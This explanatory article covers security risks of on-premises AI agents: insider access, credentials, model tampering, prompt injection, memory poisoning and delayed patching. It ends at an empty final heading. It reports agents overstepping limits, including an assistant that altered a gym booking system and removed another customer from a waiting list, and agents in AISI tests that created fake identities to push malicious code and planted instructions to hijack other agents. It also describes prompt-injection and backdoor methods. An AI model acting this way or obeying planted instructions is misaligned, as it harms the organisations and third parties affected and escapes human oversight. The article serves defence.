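# Security risks of on-premises AI agents: insider access and delayed patching

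## What is an on-premises AI agent, and who controls each part of it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose the steps of a task and then carries them out, for instance by searching files, sending messages or changing records. An on-premises agent runs on hardware that the organisation using it owns or physically controls, typically servers in its own building or data centre. A provider-hosted agent runs in a supplier's data centres, and customers reach it over the internet. Google, Microsoft and IBM released products in 2025 and 2026 that let customers run large models or agents on their own sites. An organisation that installs an on-premises agent gains control over where its data go. It also takes on maintenance that a supplier would otherwise do, and its staff gain access to hardware that would otherwise be in the supplier's data centre.

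### The parts of an agent

Six national cyber agencies describe an agent, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, as a language model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to systems of this kind, also count the ordinary software around the model, such as user interfaces and databases. For questions of access and repair, seven parts matter:

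- The model is a file of learned numbers, the model weights. Whoever holds the file can copy or alter the model.
- The inference server is the software that loads the weights and answers requests to the model.
- The agent runtime, also known as a harness, connects the model to its instructions, memory and tools, and to an environment where commands can run.
- Tools are the programs and connections through which the runtime searches, writes or sends.
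- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems to the agent.
- Persistent state is the memory, instructions and configuration that the agent keeps between tasks.
- Logs record which person or program did what, and under whose authority.

Persistent state is the least familiar of these. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, count a file as persistent state if changing it can influence the agent's later decisions, tool use or retained knowledge. In an agent that handles IT problems, a rule to open tickets only for the person asking is an instruction, a record of last month's outage is memory, and a nightly schedule for closing stale tickets is configuration. The agent has to rewrite some of this material during normal work, so an organisation cannot simply lock all of it.

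Suppose a company's internal agent answers staff questions from company records and opens tickets with the IT department. An employee writes that she can no longer log in to the expenses system. The runtime builds a prompt, a single block of text containing the agent's standing instructions, anything relevant from its memory, a description of each tool and her question. It sends the prompt to the inference server, which runs it through the model and returns the output. The model cannot search anything itself, so it outputs a short structured request that names the records search and supplies a query. The runtime then runs the search by presenting the agent's credential to the records system, which checks it and returns a help page and a notice about recent password changes.

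The runtime then adds both documents to the prompt and sends it all to the inference server again. The model's output now names the ticketing tool and contains the text of a ticket. The runtime presents a credential to the ticketing system, which creates the ticket and returns its number. The model then runs once more to write the reply that the employee reads. Afterwards, the runtime may save a note about her login trouble to memory. If logging is on throughout, the runtime, the inference server, the records system and the ticketing system each have a record of part of what happened.

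The model receives the documents along with the question, so whoever operates the inference server can see both company records and what staff ask about them. The ability to open a ticket comes from the credential, so someone who steals it may be able to open tickets without going through the model.

### Four arrangements

The parts can run on different machines and even belong to different owners. Spectro Cloud, an infrastructure software company, sells a platform that supervises agents on ordinary server processors, without graphics chips, according to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026). Large models usually need graphics chips, so an organisation can host the runtime cheaply itself and keep the model elsewhere. Four arrangements cover most cases in practice.

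In a fully on-premises, air-gapped arrangement, every part runs on site and no network connection leads outside. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, describes Microsoft's version, in which the control plane (the software administrators use to configure and manage the machines) also runs on the customer's site. When the same product is connected, its control plane stays in Microsoft's cloud.

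A fully on-premises system with a network connection also keeps the model and the runtime on site, but the supplier can deliver updates over the connection and, if the customer agrees, do part of the administration. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a connected product whose software Google maintains on the customer's own hardware. Google Cloud's documentation, *Google Distributed Cloud*, instead describes the connected version as Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre, and lists a separate software-only version for machines the customer already has. The term "on-premises" therefore specifies where a machine is located but not who maintains it.

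With the runtime on-premises and a remote model, the organisation runs the agent, and a model provider processes its requests elsewhere. Bob, IBM's agent for software development, can work this way or fully on site, depending on the model. IBM does not supply the model, according to Clubic's *Avec Bob en local, IBM promet une IA de développement souveraine* (2026). Customers can run Nvidia's Nemotron or Poolside's Laguna locally, but Bob can use the supported models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI only by connecting to an outside service. A product announcement can leave it unclear where the model runs. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its coding agent Codex would connect with company data on Dell's on-premises platform, but did not commit in the announcement to running the model itself on Dell hardware.

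In the provider-hosted arrangement the supplier operates both the runtime and the model, and the customer supplies data, permissions and tasks.

The table shows the usual division of work. An entry of only "organisation" or "provider" means that party's staff administer and patch the part and can observe it. Contracts can shift any of these duties.

| Part | Fully on-premises, air-gapped | Fully on-premises, networked | Runtime on-premises, remote model | Provider-hosted |
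|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Organisation; new versions need a controlled transfer onto the site | Organisation, or a supplier that manages the software | Provider | Provider |
| Inference server | Organisation; fixes need a controlled transfer | Organisation, or a supplier that manages the software | Provider; the organisation sees only requests and replies | Provider |
| Agent runtime | Organisation; fixes need a controlled transfer | Organisation, or a supplier that manages the software | Organisation | Provider; the organisation sees what the service displays |
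| Tools and connected systems | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation; tool results also reach the provider | Provider for built-in tools; organisation for its own systems and connectors |
| Credentials | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Provider protects those it stores; organisation decides what they permit |
| Persistent state | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation; whatever enters a prompt also reaches the provider | Provider stores it; organisation can see or edit what the service allows |
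| Logs | Organisation | Organisation; a managing supplier may receive operating data | Organisation for the runtime and tools; provider for the model service | Provider; organisation keeps logs of its own systems and any records the provider shares |

A supplier of a closed model may also encrypt the weights it installs at a customer's site, so that the customer's administrators can run the model but not read the weights.

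OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, makes a simpler distinction between enterprise-managed and platform-managed agents. An enterprise-managed agent runs on infrastructure the enterprise controls. The enterprise manages the runtime, credentials and access rules, while a model provider supplies the model's answers and processes the data the agent sends. A platform-managed agent runs on the provider's platform and harness, and the provider takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service, including keeping customers separate from one another. The customer still decides who may use the agent, which data it may read, what it is authorised to do and when a person must approve an action.

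OpenAI's distinction fits the two right-hand columns of the table but does not cover an organisation that also runs the model. Such an organisation is responsible for the weights and the inference server too, and must operate them itself unless it pays someone else to. OpenAI's guide does cover a mixed case. If a provider-hosted agent reaches company systems through a connector on the company's own server, the company is still responsible for managing the connector, even though the request came from outside.

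### On-premises and self-hosted

Much of the evidence about agent security concerns self-hosted software, which is not always on-premises. The user installs and maintains self-hosted software, either on their own hardware or on machines rented from a cloud company. Chen and colleagues call an agent self-hosted if its runtime and persistent state sit on a host that the user controls, whether the model is local or remote. IBM (2026) uses the term for installations of Bob on company premises, in private clouds, in sovereign clouds (which operate under a particular country's or region's legal requirements) and on air-gapped networks. Conversely, a machine that Google maintains inside a customer's data centre is on-premises but not self-hosted in the ordinary sense.

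Some findings about self-hosted software apply to on-premises agents better than others, depending on what they measure. A study of how slowly users install updates is fairly good evidence, because in both cases users usually have to install the updates themselves. A count of servers open to the internet is weaker evidence, because it may include many rented machines and leaves out air-gapped systems. Studies of rented machines are also of little use for judging what a technician can do with a key to the server room, because the cloud company's staff hold that key.

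### Why organisations choose on-premises agents

Data location and regulation are the most commonly given reasons for running AI on-premises. Google made its Gemini models generally available for air-gapped installation in August 2025 and offered them in preview for connected sites. Customers wanted them because of strict rules on data residency (the country or site where data must stay), according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Early adopters included three Singapore government technology bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI (SC Media, *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*). IBM makes the same case for the self-hosted version of Bob, which became generally available on 30 September 2026 (Mishra and Sundaresan, 2026, *IBM Bob expands to self-hosted environments for sensitive and mission-critical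 enterprise software*). *IBM’s Bob wants to move in* (Cooter, 2026) describes the intended buyers as companies in heavily regulated fields or with sensitive source code.

Latency, the delay while data travel to a distant server and back, matters in factories. In Sambi's announcement, the head of Samsung SDS says local Gemini models allow real-time quality control and maintenance forecasts without that delay. Local machines can also cost less, because providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text, and an agent that works through long documents uses many. Lagonsin (2026), in *Strike48 launches on-premises AI security appliance*, reports that avoiding these charges is part of the appeal of a new appliance for security teams, which comes with the models already loaded. The appliance also works on air-gapped networks, where teams cannot use a provider-hosted agent.

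Nearly all of this comes from companies with something to sell. IBM cites a survey by its own research institute in which 68% of executives called data residency and sovereignty requirements across countries challenging. It also cites a forecast by the analyst firm Futurum Research that hybrid and edge installations will make up 44% of the AI infrastructure market by 2030. Neither figure shows how many agents run on-premises today, because the survey measured how hard executives find these requirements and the forecast covers all AI. The reasons themselves are plausible, and none of them requires an on-premises agent to be harder to attack.

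### Prompt injection, CVEs and severity scores

An agent can fail because of the text it reads or because of faults in its software. Prompt injection is a failure of the first kind, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them. It works because the model receives its real instructions and the retrieved documents together as text, and cannot reliably distinguish which has authority. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email whose text causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. A doctored help page could similarly mislead the company's ticketing agent. Keeping the model on site doesn't prevent this, because the agent still reads the page.

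Software faults have a longer-established system of record. A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets vendors, users and security researchers be sure they mean the same fault. Moia and colleagues cite CVE-2024-8309, among others, to show that these records now cover all types of software used to build and run language models. Many faults also receive a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counted as critical. The score is higher if, for instance, an attacker can exploit the fault over a network, needs no account, or could read and alter data. The basic score measures the severity of the fault itself and gives little indication of whether anyone is attacking it or whether a particular company has exposed the software.

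Installing a new version of the software usually fixes a vulnerability that has a CVE identifier. Prompt injection has no such general fix, although developers do repair particular routes by which it causes harm. An organisation that runs its own agent therefore needs to install fixes promptly and limit what the agent can do when a prompt injection succeeds.

### More people with access, and more fixes to install

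If a provider hosted the ticketing agent, the company's system administrators would have no access to the runtime, the memory files or the inference server. When the company runs all seven parts in-house, its administrators can access these components, and so may backup operators, database staff and anyone who services the hardware. People with this kind of legitimate privileged or physical access are administrator insiders, and running the agent in-house increases their number. The employee who lost access to the expenses system is a user insider, because she may give the agent tasks but has no administrative rights over it. Her position is much the same wherever the agent runs.

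The company also becomes responsible for installing patches. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, applies mainly to organisations that run AI systems developed by others on premises or in private clouds, and it tells them to patch the hardware too, including processors and memory. A provider that hosts an agent can fix a fault for all its customers at once by updating its own servers, but when the maker of an on-premises runtime releases a fix, the company's copy stays vulnerable until someone installs it. The time between release and installation is the patching gap, and each layer, from the hardware up to the agent's tools, can have its own.

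## What can administrators and others with direct access do to an on-premises agent?

An administrator with full control of the machines that run an on-premises agent can usually read what staff ask it, use its credentials in other systems, change how it behaves, copy its model and delete its logs. Administrators have long had similar power over ordinary servers. An agent adds to that power because it has access to many other systems and a small change to its instructions or model can affect everyone who uses it.

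### Who has direct access

Several kinds of people can be administrator insiders:

- System administrators run the operating systems beneath the runtime and the inference server. They can usually open any file on those machines and inspect programs while they run.
- Database administrators control the records the agent searches, and sometimes the database that holds its memory.
- Network administrators control the connections between the runtime, the inference server and the tools. They can cut or redirect traffic, and can read any that is unencrypted.
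- Machine-learning engineers install, test and retrain models, and often write the agent's standing instructions.
- Contractors may do any of these jobs for a few months, with the same access as permanent staff.
- The supplier's support staff may log in remotely to make repairs. On an air-gapped site they have to come in person or guide a local administrator.
- Technicians, and anyone else with a key to the server room, can remove a drive, attach a device or switch the machine off.

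In a large company, different people usually hold these roles, and few of them have access to everything. In a small company, the same person may run the servers, the databases and the agent, so nobody else is well placed to notice a change.

### Prompts, records and credentials

Suppose an employee asks the company's ticketing agent how to book time off for an operation, and the agent retrieves her leave record. Her question and the record are now both in the model's prompt. An administrator of the runtime or the inference server can read that prompt in a log file, or in the machine's memory while the model is working, even if they aren't allowed to open leave records in the records system.

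The NSA and its partners advise organisations to encrypt model outputs and logs in storage and keep the keys in a separate hardware module. This encryption protects the data on a stolen drive. Unless the hardware supports confidential computing, it does less against an administrator of the running system, because the software has to decrypt the text before the model can process it.

Reading an agent's prompts leaves little trace. The agent works as before, and the only sign may be a log entry showing that an administrator opened a file, which administrators often have good reason to do. If a provider hosted the agent, the company's administrators could not read files on the provider's machines. They could still read data in any connected system they administer, and some services let a customer's account administrators export conversations.

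An administrator can use stolen credentials to make changes in other systems as well as to read data. The runtime needs access to the credentials it presents to those systems, so an administrator who controls the runtime can generally get them too. If the administrator uses one to open a ticket directly, the ticketing system logs the agent as the author. Investigators would have to use the time, the network address or the lack of a matching request to infer that a person was responsible.

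An agent can also keep using a person's credentials after that person leaves the organisation. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* relays a story from Rob Juncker, chief product officer of the security company Mimecast, about an employee who gave an agent their own login to gather research. The agent copied the organisation's entire file store to a cloud storage account. When the employee later left, the IT department did not disable the login, and the agent kept running until security tools detected an unusual volume of automated requests. The article does not name the organisation, so the story is hard to check. A departing administrator could leave an agent with far more powerful credentials.

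A provider that hosts an agent normally stores the agent's connector credentials where the customer's staff cannot retrieve them. This makes the credentials harder to steal, but an administrator of the ticketing system could still misuse their own account or issue a new credential.

### Instructions and configuration

Changing what an agent does may take only a small edit to a text file. If an administrator deleted the ticketing agent's rule to open tickets only for the person asking, any employee might be able to request a password reset in a colleague's name. An administrator could also switch off a human approval step or give the agent a new tool.

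Edits like these are hard to notice while using the agent, because it still answers ordinary questions correctly. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to monitor configuration settings for unauthorised changes, which in practice means comparing the settings with an approved copy. This works well for standing instructions, which should rarely change, but less well for memory, which the agent rewrites during normal work.

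A change at xAI in May 2025 shows that a provider's staff can tamper with instructions too. xAI's chatbot, Grok, began including theories about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's promise to publish Grok's standing instructions and add checks on employees' changes to them. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

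If xAI's own account is accurate, one person got past an existing review process, and a company running its own agent may have no such process. Grok also replies in public on the social network X, where many people could see that something was wrong. Far fewer people would see the replies of an internal agent with fifty users, so a subtler change could go unnoticed for a long time.

A customer's administrators can usually also edit some of a provider-hosted agent's instructions and permissions, because the service has to let them set up the agent. But the provider can record each edit in a log that the administrators cannot alter.

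### The model

A model learns to refuse requests during training, and its weights store what it learns. Someone who can alter the weights can train the model further until it refuses less, or replace it with a different one. Researchers call such retraining harmful fine-tuning, and Moia and colleagues list a 2024 survey of these attacks. They also mention backdoor attacks, in which an attacker typically trains a model to misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

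The main danger to the company is what an altered model can do with the agent's access. An administrator who only wants a model with fewer refusals can download one and run it at home, but the ticketing agent's model chooses which records to search and which tickets to open. If the company relies on that model to refuse requests for colleagues' personal files, an administrator can remove the safeguard by retraining the model. Permission checks enforced by the records system itself would still apply, whatever the model outputs.

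Ordinary use may not reveal that someone has altered the model. A more reliable test is to compare the model's hash with a stored copy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The NSA and its partners recommend storing a hash of each model release in a secure place. The test fails if the same administrator can replace both the model and the stored hash, and it doesn't show what an alteration does.

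Copying the weights does the company little harm if it uses an openly available model, because anyone can download the same file. The harm is greater if the company has fine-tuned the model on its own documents. Models can memorise training data, as Moia and colleagues note, so a copy may reveal some of the documents' contents. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so transferring one over the network may stand out, but administrators also move such files for ordinary reasons such as backups.

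With a provider-hosted agent, the customer's staff never hold the weights, so they cannot copy or overwrite them. Some providers let customers fine-tune a separate version of a model, but the provider runs the training and can test the result.

### Licensed weights on a customer's premises

A developer that keeps a model in its own data centres controls who can access the weights. If it licenses the model for on-premises use, each customer's site holds another copy, managed by people the developer did not hire. One careless customer can then expose the weights, even if the developer guards its own copy closely.

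The NSA and its partners call model weights a particularly critical component to protect, because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. A thief gets the benefit of all that at almost no cost, and can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals. A developer can close an account when it detects misuse of a model it hosts, but it cannot recall a stolen copy or see who is using it.

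The customer still has a working model after someone copies the weights, so unless its contract makes it liable, it has less reason than the developer to pay for strong protection. At its own site, though, only the customer can carry out most of the measures that the NSA and its partners recommend. These include isolating the storage that holds the weights, disabling hardware connections that the system does not need, and limiting access to a few privileged users under two-person control.

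Suppliers that install encrypted weights depend less on the customer to protect them. But an administrator who can read the machine's memory may still be able to read the decrypted weights, as with prompts and logs, unless the hardware supports confidential computing.

### Logs

Whoever controls the machine that runs the agent can usually delete or edit the logs stored there to hide any of the actions described so far. Someone who checks the logs would easily notice a missing day but could overlook a few missing lines.

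An administrator who erases an agent's logs may leave evidence in other systems. If an administrator used the ticketing agent's credential to open a ticket and then erased the runtime's logs, the ticketing system would still contain a ticket that matches no logged request. An administrator who also ran the ticketing system could delete that ticket too. With a provider-hosted agent, a dishonest employee of the customer could delete the customer's own logs but not the provider's. A company that runs its own agent can get similar protection by sending copies of its logs to a system that the agent's administrators do not control.

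### Why one administrator account becomes more valuable

Someone who administers an agent's runtime may be able to reach the company records, the ticketing system and whatever else the agent uses. Without the agent, they would need separate access to each system, and each might have its own administrator who could notice the access. The agent's prompts and memory also gather material from these systems in one place, which saves a thief the work of searching for it.

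Some companies give their agents wide access. In another of Juncker's examples, a company that wanted to automate its marketing gave agents access to all of its customer data, sales records and internal communications. Anyone who controlled the agents' runtime could probably have reached all of it.

How much an agent adds to an administrator's power depends on what the administrator could do before. In a small firm where one person administers every system, the agent mostly adds convenience. In a bank that separates the staff who run servers from the staff who manage customer accounts, an agent with broad credentials can give the server staff access to those accounts. Limiting the agent's credentials to a few actions reduces this effect but also makes the agent less capable.

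An administrator's login also becomes more valuable to outsiders. Someone who steals it through a phishing email gets the same access as the administrator, including access to any credentials the runtime holds.

### Two cases of sabotage

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On 1 February 2025, Sohaib looked up a person's password in a government complaints database and gave it to his brother. The company dismissed both men by video call on 18 February, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Over several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the Department of Justice's May 2026 press release *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

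Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that the company had disabled Sohaib's account during the call but left Muneeb's active. Muneeb blocked changes to some databases, deleted others and destroyed logs. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he had locked out other users and begun deleting within six minutes. The Department of Justice alleges in the indictment that about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

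Prosecutors also allege that Muneeb transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Department of Justice's page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims reports that Muneeb later tried to withdraw the plea. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, a firearms offence and conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

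The agencies in this case stored their data with an outside company, whose staff destroyed it. Hosting with a provider protects a customer from sabotage by its own administrators but, as happened here, exposes it to sabotage by the provider's staff.

In the second case, the employee's change took effect after he lost access. Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio-based company that reduced his responsibilities and system access in 2018. He then planted code that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account. When the company placed him on leave in September 2019, the code ran automatically and affected thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

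Promptly removing Muneeb Akhter's account would probably have prevented much of the damage he did, but in Lu's case, disabling the account caused the damage. When an agent's administrator leaves, the company therefore needs to close the account and also check the agent's scheduled tasks, instructions and memory, any of which could still contain a hidden change.

Neither case involved an AI agent, and the Grok incident involved a provider-hosted chatbot. These incidents are evidence that staff sometimes abuse privileged access. The risk to on-premises agents is an inference from the similar access their administrators have.

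### How often insiders cause harm

Few recorded data breaches involve deliberate abuse by staff. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (Data Breach Investigations Report) classifies the people responsible for 22,345 breaches. Insiders were involved in 12% of them, honest mistakes included, down from 18% a year earlier. In a breakdown of 1,000 breaches involving insiders, 75% were attributed to ordinary users and 19% to system administrators. If those 1,000 are typical, system administrators were involved in about 2% of all breaches, mistakes included.

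Verizon counts 766 breaches in a separate category, privilege misuse, for people who misuse access they legitimately hold. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts the category's share of all breaches at 3%, compared with 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. Verizon attributes part of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, for instance when employees emailed company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and a grudge in 4%.

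Verizon's 12% excludes some people who might tamper with an agent, because Verizon counts former employees as outsiders and outsourced IT support as partners. Verizon also defines a breach as requiring confirmed disclosure of data. If an administrator deleted an agent's memory without exposing any data, Verizon would record an incident but not a breach.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by the insider-risk company DTEX, attributes 53% of insider incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to credential theft. The 27% is much higher than Verizon's 3%, but it is a share of insider incidents alone, while Verizon's figure is a share of all breaches. The researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents. All the organisations had experienced at least one material insider event, so the data can't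 be used to estimate how common such events are among organisations in general.

*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) defines malicious insiders as employees or other authorised people who use their data access for harmful, unethical or illegal activities, which covers far more than tampering by administrators. TechTarget describes the 20% as "compromised or manipulated users", but the study includes outsiders who steal an employee's login, and some of those employees may have done nothing wrong.

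The figures from both studies cover all kinds of IT and don't separate AI agents from other systems. They suggest that deliberate sabotage by administrators is uncommon, but they probably miss some cases. Verizon notes that insider breaches are hard to detect in real time because the person is often using access the employer granted. It also warns that a malicious employee can occasionally do more damage than an outside attack, especially with privileged access.

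An administrator might also act under pressure from an outsider. Verizon reports data from NetClean, whose software monitors almost 270,000 work computers. About 1 in 500 employees had opened material that could expose them to blackmail. The data don't measure how many outsiders have tried to coerce them.

Ordinary users, as well as administrators, misuse their access. In a breakdown of 89 misuse breaches, Verizon found that ordinary users were responsible for 54%.

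## How can an agent's own access be turned against the organisation?

An agent with valid credentials can harm the organisation that runs it even if nobody tampers with its files or its model. People often call this the "AI insider threat", but the phrase covers three different problems:

- In user misuse, an employee who may give the agent tasks asks it to do something the employee has no right to do.
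- In a takeover, an attacker uses prompt injection to direct an agent that is working for someone else.
- In overreach, the agent takes harmful steps that nobody asked for while trying to finish a legitimate task.

### The patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give an example of user misuse. A company's agent installs security updates on its devices and has permission to change files almost anywhere on them. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. Firewall logs record traffic into and out of a network, so deleting them could hide data theft. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

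Suppose the insider works in accounts. The model requests two actions, installing the patch and deleting the firewall logs, and the runtime presents the agent's credential for each. The system that stores the logs confirms that the agent may change them, then deletes them. No system checks whether someone in accounts may delete firewall logs. The same system would have refused if the insider had tried to delete them from her own account.

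The agent in this example is a confused deputy, a trusted program with wide permissions that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. The agencies use the term for another scenario, in which an agent approves purchases and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who gains control of a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. In the audit logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

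Training the model to refuse suspicious requests would not reliably solve this. Companies routinely delete old logs, and an IT administrator could send the same message for a good reason. The request is improper because of who sent it. The model can't reliably identify the sender from the text, so software outside the model has to check who it is.

### Checking the user, the agent and the task

The request fails if the company allows an action only when the user, the agent and the task all permit it. In set notation, where ∩ means "what these sets have in common":

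allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The six agencies recommend the parts of this rule, though they don't word it this way. They advise organisations to verify who is making a request, limit an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires, and recheck authorisation for each request.

The table applies the rule to the patching agent, assuming that the company lets any employee request an approved patch.

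| Request | User permits? | Agent permits? | Task permits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accounts employee asks for an approved patch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| She also asks the agent to delete firewall logs | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| A firewall administrator asks for the same deletion during a patching job | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| The administrator asks for it as part of an approved log clean-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

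The third row shows why the rule includes the task. A firewall administrator and the agent may both delete logs, but installing a patch doesn't require deleting them. If the company removed all of the agent's access to the logs, as the agencies recommend, the agent would refuse all three deletions, including the legitimate one.

Something other than the model has to define the task. If the runtime relied on the model's description of the task, that description could reasonably include both patching the devices and deleting the logs, because the message asked for both. The company could instead tie the agent's permissions to an approved change request or to a fixed list of jobs. The agencies likewise want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They also want any request to delete logs held until someone has reviewed it.

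In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on approvals granted when it started up. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling component can use those approvals to reach account-management functions. The company therefore has to apply the rule to every action, which it can do with short-lived credentials and checks in each connected system.

Applied strictly, the rule would make some agents much less useful, because companies often want an agent to do things that its users can't do themselves. The accounts employee in the first row can't install a patch herself, but the company has given her the right to request one. Such exceptions are safer if they are narrow, because a right to request one approved patch is easier to reason about than a right to request "maintenance", which could allow the log deletion again.

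The rule also does little to stop people misusing access they legitimately have. A salesperson who is allowed to read every customer record could ask an agent to compile them all in the week before joining a competitor. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. In IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026), Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult warns that an agent that can read several data sources, retrieve passwords or keys, and use administrative interfaces could combine these abilities in ways nobody considered when approving each permission.

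An agent's memory can let employees bypass access permissions. If a ticketing agent saves a note about one employee's surgery, a colleague might later get that information from the agent without opening the leave records. The runtime has to check permissions when it reads from memory as well as when it searches company records.

### Takeover through planted content

An agent can be taken over even when the person who gives it a task has done nothing wrong. Suppose an employee in purchasing asks an agent to summarise a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to email the company's other contracts to an outside address. If the model follows the hidden text, the runtime presents valid credentials to fetch the contracts and send them. Both the employee and the agent are allowed to read contracts and send email, so checks on the user and the agent would pass.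 Only the task check would fail, because summarising an invoice doesn't require sending anything.

The attacker could also be an employee with few permissions, who writes the instructions into an IT ticket and waits for an administrator to ask the agent about it. If the agent followed the instructions, it would act with the administrator's permissions. The ticketing system would record who wrote the ticket, but the logs of the later actions would list only the agent and the administrator.

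Planted instructions can outlast the task if the agent saves them to memory or other persistent state. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a web page that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. By then the page is no longer in the prompt, and the runtime loads the altered memory as the agent's own. Chu calls this a production incident but cites no source, so it is better to treat it as an illustration.

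Experiments provide better evidence. In one that Chu cites, called MINJA, researchers used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in agents' memory, with a 98.2% success rate. That figure measures how often the entries reached memory, not how often they led to harm. Because the method doesn't need access to the memory files, any employee who shares an agent with a common memory could try it, and the effects could reach colleagues with wider permissions. Another experiment in Chu's survey showed that planted entries can redirect an agent's actions in later tasks.

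It is hard to say how well defences work against such delayed attacks, because none of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that persist from one session to the next. The survey covers 116 papers but largely leaves out company advisories and security conference talks, so it may miss tests that companies have run themselves.

Attackers have already targeted the configuration of AI agents used at work. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, attacked software development systems in May and June 2026. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages, and the attackers stole some credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices. The second put backdoors in 32 packages for Red Hat's cloud services. The malware used AI coding assistants' configuration files, including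 those of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave it ways to keep running malicious code.

Coding assistants typically run on a developer's computer and call a remote model, so these attacks are relevant to companies that host only the runtime. They are weaker evidence about prompt injection, because SC Media describes malware exploiting configuration files, not a model following hidden instructions. They show that attackers see an agent's configuration as a good place to hide. SC Media doesn't report how many assistants ran the malicious code.

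### Overreach in ordinary use

An agent can also break rules without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about a person who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the change. The agency calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

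This was a consumer service, and the agency was relying on a news report, but a workplace agent could do something similar. An agent asked to book a meeting room might cancel a colleague's reservation if its credential allowed it to edit every booking. The user part of the intersection rule would prevent that if the employee had no right to cancel other people's bookings.

### The AISI tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, reported more serious overreach in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents powered by seven models tried to solve a cyber security challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses, to measure the models' full capabilities.

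In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they weren't independent of each other.

In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to take over other organisations' AI agents by leaving instructions where it reasoned they might read and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

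The design of the test partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. However, some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### The Hugging Face break-in

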